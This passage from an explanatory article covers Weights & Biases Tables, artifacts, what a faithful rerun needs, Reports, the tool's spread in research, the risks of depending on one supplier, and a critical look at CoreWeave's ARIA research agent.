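    table.add_data(image_id, wandb.Image(image), guess, truth)
run.log({"predictions": table})
```

Every table row needs one value per column. The longer example in Weights & Biases' *Log tables* defines 14 columns but adds rows of four values, so readers who copy it will need to correct the mismatch.

To compare two models, the user opens both Tables and merges them on a shared column, the join key, so that each row shows both models' predictions for one image. Weights & Biases' *Visualize and analyze tables* suggests a filename or a running number as the key. A filename is safer because if a script numbers the images after shuffling them, image 12 may be a different picture in each Table, and the merged view will then compare unrelated predictions without warning.

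The paired rows also allow a better test of whether a new model has improved. Suppose it corrects 60 of the old model's errors and makes 40 new ones. Accuracy rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but the 9,900 images on which both models were right or both were wrong don't show which is better. If the models were equally good, the other 100 would split evenly on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A 60–40 split is two standard deviations from even, which suggests an improvement but could still be chance.

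The server stores Tables as artifacts, so each has versions and a place in the lineage graph. A Table holds up to 200,000 rows by default, enough to log 10,000 test images after each of 20 epochs. Users can raise the limit, but the web pages will probably slow down. Weights & Biases' *Log tables* describes three ways to log a Table. In the default mode, the Table can't be changed once the script logs it. "Mutable" mode replaces the whole Table at each update, which is slow for large Tables. "Incremental" mode adds only the new rows, but the run's workspace shows only the latest 100 batches. For long runs, the company suggests logging batches during training and one complete Table at the end.

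A Table can also point to rows in another Table, so recording how a dataset was split takes little storage. In a worked example from Weights & Biases, the records of 1,700 hospital patients take up 742.7 kB. The three Tables that assign the patients to training, validation and testing hold only row numbers and total 13.2 kB. Anyone checking a validation score later can see which 170 patients it came from.

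### What a rerun needs

According to Weights & Biases' *Publish and share your ML models and datasets*, the Registry and its lineage records let users "rebuild any model and reproduce any task". That is too strong. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs* names five things that determine a result, and the tool captures few of them in full without the user's help:

| What a rerun needs | What the tool records by itself | What the user has to do |
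|---|---|---|
| Config | Only the values the script passes to it | Include every setting that affects the result |
| Code version | Usually the Git commit | Commit all changes before starting, and check that the run shows the commit |
| Software environment | The Python version and the hardware | Save a file with the exact version of every package |
| Random seeds | Nothing, unless the script puts them in the config | Set the seed in every library and log it |
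| Data | Nothing, unless the script declares an artifact | Log the dataset and use a numbered version |

Someone else can use the commit to fetch the code only if the researcher has pushed it to a shared repository. The tool can also save a copy of the code, but an administrator may have to enable this first. The Kempner Institute recommends storing the software environment's package file as an artifact so that it stays with the experiment.

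A script that loads "digits:latest" will get a different dataset once someone logs a new version, even if the code hasn't changed. Both the Kempner Institute and NVIDIA advise giving an explicit version such as v3. Writing "v3" in the config isn't enough, because that is only text and doesn't fetch anything.

A rerun with all five can still give different results. Some GPU operations add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so the rounding errors vary too. Results can also change with the GPU model, library versions and number of processes. The Kempner Institute therefore treats a fixed seed as a way to reduce variation and doesn't expect identical results. For most purposes a comparable result is enough. If accuracy normally varies by half a percentage point between seeds, a rerun that scores 79.7% instead of 80.0% has reproduced the result.

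Tracing a model also depends on keeping its artifacts. Deleted artifacts can't be recovered, and teams can set artifacts to expire automatically to save space or comply with privacy law. If a run's dataset expired after 30 days, the run still has its curves and config, but nobody can train the model again unless the team kept a copy of the data elsewhere.

Artifacts work well when a dataset changes between runs, because each run can point to its own version. They are less suited to a database that gains new rows every minute, because the script has to export a fixed copy before training. If the export is one large file, every new version stores the whole file again.

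Artifacts also offer little help when several people edit the same data. Suppose Ana and Ben each start a draft from v3, and Ana corrects the labels in one file while Ben corrects another. Ana logs her draft as v4, then Ben logs his as v5. Because Ben started from v3, v5 doesn't contain Ana's corrections, and a script that loads "latest" will train without them. Ana and Ben have to notice this themselves, whereas Git would reject Ben's push to the shared branch until he had merged Ana's changes.

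## Reports, and how the tool became a default in research

A Report is a web page where the author combines text with charts of selected runs. It is better for showing results to other people than a workspace, which plots the whole project and leaves visitors to work out which runs matter. Unlike a published paper, a Report doesn't have to be reviewed first, and its charts can change after people have read it.

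### Charts that change under fixed text

A Report consists of blocks. Most hold text, images or code, but a panel grid holds charts and one or more run sets, which are the selections of runs that the charts use. According to Weights & Biases' *Edit a report*, authors can select runs with a filter, such as every run with a learning rate above 0.01. They can also rename a run inside one panel grid, so a run called earnest-sunset-1 appears as "baseline" there but keeps its name in the project.

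By default, the charts in a report stay connected to the project. Suppose five runs average 80.0% accuracy, and the author writes that figure under the chart. If a colleague then logs a sixth run that matches the filter and scores 77%, the chart's average will fall to 79.5% while the figure in the text stays at 80.0%. Readers see the change when they next load the page, because Weights & Biases automatically refreshes workspaces but not Reports. The author can keep the chart from changing by clicking a snowflake icon, which freezes the run set.

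Reports can also compare runs from different projects, but only in some kinds of chart, such as line plots. A scatter plot can't use a column that only the second project logged, and the suggested workaround is to move the runs into one project.

An author can show a private Report to an outsider by sending a view-only link. The link contains a secret token, so anyone who has it can view the Report without logging in. Visitors can zoom in on charts and read off values, but they can't open the runs behind them, according to Weights & Biases' *Cross-project reports*. A reviewer with the link could read a loss curve but couldn't look up the run's config unless the project were made public.

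Deleting a run removes its record from the project, and Weights & Biases' *How can I recover deleted runs* says users have seven days to restore it. The run's line presumably disappears from any live chart in the Report. Freezing may not help, because the company describes it only as protection against later runs. The user can also delete the run's artifacts, which is permanent. Weights & Biases' *Delete runs* warns that this includes artifacts linked to the Registry, so someone tidying up old runs could delete a model that colleagues are using.

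Exporting the Report is safer for a figure that has to last, such as one in a thesis. Weights & Biases' *Clone and export reports* describes how to export to PDF or LaTeX, the typesetting format common in science. The LaTeX download contains an editable text file and images of the charts, which no longer depend on the runs.

### What researchers have published

Reinforcement learning researchers usually publish learning curves but seldom the numbers behind them, so anyone comparing a new method with an old one often has to train the old one again. In *Open RL Benchmark*, Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by collecting nearly 25,000 runs from 12 software libraries in public Weights & Biases projects. The runs total 72,000 hours, or just over eight years.

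One example in the paper uses PPO, a widely used algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The researchers tested a simpler way to make this estimate, which was to add up the rewards that actually followed. They trained only the changed version, three times in each of 15 environments, and compared it with results for ordinary PPO already in the collection. This took 45 new runs, and training ordinary PPO as well would have taken another 45. The changed version did worse on Atari games and about as well elsewhere.

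Each experiment in the collection also comes with its settings, package versions and exact command. For runs made with CleanRL, one of the 12 libraries, a small program turns these into instructions for repeating the run. The instructions download the code from Weights & Biases' servers, so they work only while the company keeps those files online. Although the runs share one tracker, Huang and colleagues note that the libraries evaluate their models differently and use different names for similar metrics.

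Open language-model projects publish fewer runs, but far more expensive ones. For its first OLMo models, the Allen Institute for AI released every metric it had logged to Weights & Biases, according to *OLMo* (2024). It also released more than 500 checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart, so someone who notices a jump in the loss can load a model from within 500 steps of it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) links to training logs for seven models, at least three of them on Weights & Biases. Developing the larger Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, so very few people could afford to repeat it just to see how the loss changed.

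Marin, an open project that also builds language models, uses Reports as a kind of lab notebook. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* has 16 entries, each pairing a Report with a one-line conclusion. In five of them, the conclusion is that a change made no major difference or wasn't worth it. For example, adding specially formatted Wikipedia text near the end of training brought "No major improvement compared to control". Papers rarely include results like this, so other teams may spend computing time rediscovering them.

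Outsiders also commented while Marin was training its 32-billion-parameter model, whose logs are public on Weights & Biases. The loss spiked much more often than it had in the 8-billion-parameter model. According to Marin, some people said the run was doomed and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The Marin model card records that the team later tried several restarts and changed the model's architecture before finishing training.

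### Why people reach for it

Lukas Biewald, Chris Van Pelt and Shawn Lewis founded Weights & Biases in 2017. Biewald and Van Pelt had founded CrowdFlower, which organised people online to label training data. OpenAI was among the tracker's early users.

Many researchers at the time used TensorBoard, a free viewer from Google that reads log files from disk and plots them in a browser. It works well for one person on one machine, but sharing the curves with a colleague requires sending the files or giving access to the machine. Google later added a sharing site, TensorBoard.dev, which was already closing when Huang and colleagues wrote about it in 2024.

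Weights & Biases is a default in deep learning research if people use it unless they have a reason not to. This is a weaker claim than saying it has the most users, and it could be true in one field but not in another.

Ease of use probably helped the tool spread, since a minimal script needs only four additions. But its rivals need about as little code, so ease of use can't explain why people chose this tool over them.

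Support in training libraries matters more, because a library's users often take whatever tracker comes with it. *CleanRL* (2021) lists eight kinds of information that Weights & Biases records automatically, including the source code and videos of the program playing games. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing language models, has a plug-in for it called inspect-wandb. Published instructions can also spread the tool. *Pramana* (2026), which trains language models to reason with a classical Indian system of logic, tells anyone repeating its training to supply a Weights & Biases key, even though the project also keeps TensorBoard logs. But developers tend to support tools that are already popular, so library support is partly a result of the tool's success. CleanRL's code records metrics through TensorBoard, and users can switch to some other trackers by changing only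 about 10 lines.

Academics can use the hosted service for free. TensorBoard and MLflow are also free, but a group that wants to share results through MLflow has to run a server or pay for a hosted version. A free hosted account saves a small lab that work, so the hosting probably matters more than the price.

The web link is a better explanation, because anyone can open it, whereas TensorBoard's log files stay on the machine that wrote them. This gives researchers a reason to prefer a hosted tracker, but Comet, a rival service, has the same advantage. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, published training logs for three models, two on Weights & Biases and the largest on Comet.

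The tool also becomes more useful as colleagues adopt it. A new student whose lab keeps all its runs in one project has little reason to log elsewhere, because the student's runs wouldn't appear beside everyone else's. This effect is probably strong within a lab and weaker between labs, since most projects are private and anyone can download public results and plot them with other software. It also doesn't explain how the tool got its first users. Most likely, hosting and free accounts attracted enough early users, and habit and library support then made the tool a default.

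### Counting the users

Several kinds of evidence could show how widely researchers use the tool, and each has its own bias:

| Evidence | What inflates it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of practitioners | Recruiting people through one tool's community | People in closed labs who can't discuss their tools |
| Public code that imports wandb | Copied templates and optional features that nobody switches on | Private code |
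| Citations of the software | Several papers from one group | Papers that used the tool without citing it |
| Package downloads | Automated tests that reinstall the package each time | Many people sharing one installation |
| The company's own user counts | Dormant and duplicate accounts | People who log offline and never upload |

The usual citation for the tool is Biewald's *Experiment Tracking with Weights and Biases* (2020), which refers to the software itself. A citation is good evidence that a paper used the tool, but the habit of citing software varies between fields.

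Download counts are the easiest usage figure to find and probably the most misleading. A team of five whose automated tests reinstall the package 40 times a day produces 1,200 downloads in a 30-day month, while a lab of 50 people who share one installation produces one. The count also includes downloads by people who never used the tracker but installed another package that depends on wandb.

Surveys of a representative sample come closest to answering the question, provided they separate the tools people have tried from the one they use most. Shares in a survey that allows several answers can add up to far more than 100%, because a project like Pramana would count towards both Weights & Biases and TensorBoard.

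Named projects are easy to check, but it is hard to generalise from them because the ones that attract attention are those that publish their logs, which is much easier with a hosted tracker. A lab that keeps its log files on its own disks doesn't appear among them. The examples also aren't independent. Shengyi Huang led both CleanRL and Open RL Benchmark and is an author of the OLMo 2 paper, so these three may partly reflect one researcher's preference.

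Olmo 3, Marin and Pramana show that Weights & Biases was still a normal choice in 2025 and 2026 for projects that publish their training records, which supports calling it a default for this kind of work. They can't show what share of all researchers use it, or whether it is more widely used than MLflow or TensorBoard.

### Depending on one supplier

The most common objection to Weights & Biases is that the records sit on someone else's computers. The company also offers a dedicated cloud, which keeps each customer's data separate. A customer can run the server privately, which resolves the objection about location, but someone has to maintain it, and the customer still depends on the company for updates because the open-source licence doesn't cover the server. Offline mode keeps a run on the user's disk, but the user loses the web page, which was the main reason to use a hosted tracker.

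Hosted services also have faults. For six days in March 2026, newly logged metrics were slow to appear in charts and Reports, though no data was lost, according to IsDown's *Delayed Metrics Processing* (2026), a copy of the Weights & Biases status notice. Training can continue during such a delay, but someone deciding whether to stop an expensive run might be looking at old curves. In another incident, a forum user thought all the records of an experiment were gone, but Weights & Biases staff explained that the fault had affected only the display of charts.

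CoreWeave's ownership adds a different risk. It paid a reported $1.7 billion for Weights and Biases in 2025, and CoreWeave (2026) now lists the tracker and the Registry under CoreWeave Forge, a set of products that also includes paid training and inference (running finished models). CoreWeave describes Forge as "open to your model, framework, or cloud". It has good reason to keep that promise, because many of the tracker's users train on other companies' machines and would leave if the tracker stopped working there. But CoreWeave would also gain if the tracker worked best with its own computing services. It could improve integration with those services while keeping support for others only adequate, and users might not notice for some time.

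Neptune's users faced a more abrupt change. OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, another hosted tracker, in December 2025, and Neptune then wound down its service for outside customers, who had a few months to export their records and find another tool. Nothing suggests that CoreWeave plans to close Weights and Biases to outside customers, and it has more reason to keep the tracker open because it sells services to them. But a team that keeps its records only on a supplier's server can lose them if the supplier is sold.

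How hard it is to leave Weights & Biases depends on what a team wants to keep. New runs are easy to move to another tracker. The Allen Institute, for example, put the largest OLMo 2 log on Comet and then used Weights & Biases for at least part of Olmo 3. The numbers in old runs are also fairly easy to save. Weights & Biases' *Export Your Data from W&B* describes saving a chart's data as a CSV file, and a script can download full histories. Connections between records are harder to replace, such as lineage graphs, interactive Reports and links in other people's papers. A team can limit what it loses by exporting the history and config of important runs as soon as they finish, while it still remembers what they were for.

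MLflow suits organisations that want to control the whole system. Its server is open source, so a group can run it without a licence from a supplier and keep using it if its main developer, Databricks, stops developing it. The group does need staff time to run the server.

Trackio, Hugging Face's free tracker, makes switching easier by imitating wandb. Users can switch a simple script by changing its import line to `import trackio as wandb`. For working with old runs, the *Trackio documentation* shows `api.runs`, `run.config` and `run.delete`, which have close counterparts in wandb. However, Trackio identifies a project by its name alone, while wandb normally also uses the user or team it belongs to, and Trackio deliberately has no sweep command. Scripts that use artifacts or the Registry may need much more work. Changing the import line affects only future runs, so old ones stay on Weights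 & Biases until someone copies them.

TensorBoard or Trackio is probably enough for a student working alone. A lab whose members compare runs every day gains more from Weights & Biases. An organisation that can't send its data to an outside company should consider MLflow before paying for a private Weights & Biases server.

### ARIA

CoreWeave added an AI agent called ARIA to the tracker in June 2026. It reads a project's runs, looks for patterns and presents its findings as workspaces, charts and Reports that the whole team can see. According to SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave debuts ARIA agent to automate AI research in Weights & Biases* (2026), the company says ARIA can work through thousands of runs and tens of thousands of metrics in minutes. It also says ARIA can, without supervision, form hypotheses, launch experiments, evaluate the results and recommend what to do next.

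These are the company's descriptions of its own product, and speed doesn't show whether the findings are right. Searching that many metrics will turn up coincidences. If ARIA compared 10,000 metrics with the models' final accuracy and none were related to it, about 10 would still pass a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. An AI agent that can launch experiments could check such a finding by rerunning the experiments with new seeds. It could also launch many runs chasing coincidences, and CoreWeave sells the computing power that runs use.

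A fair test would give ARIA the runs from a project without the researchers' conclusions. Marin's experiments would suit this well because the team has published its conclusions from each one. Researchers could then rerun ARIA's suggestions with new seeds, count how many held up, and compare the GPU-hours with what an experienced person needed to get equally far.
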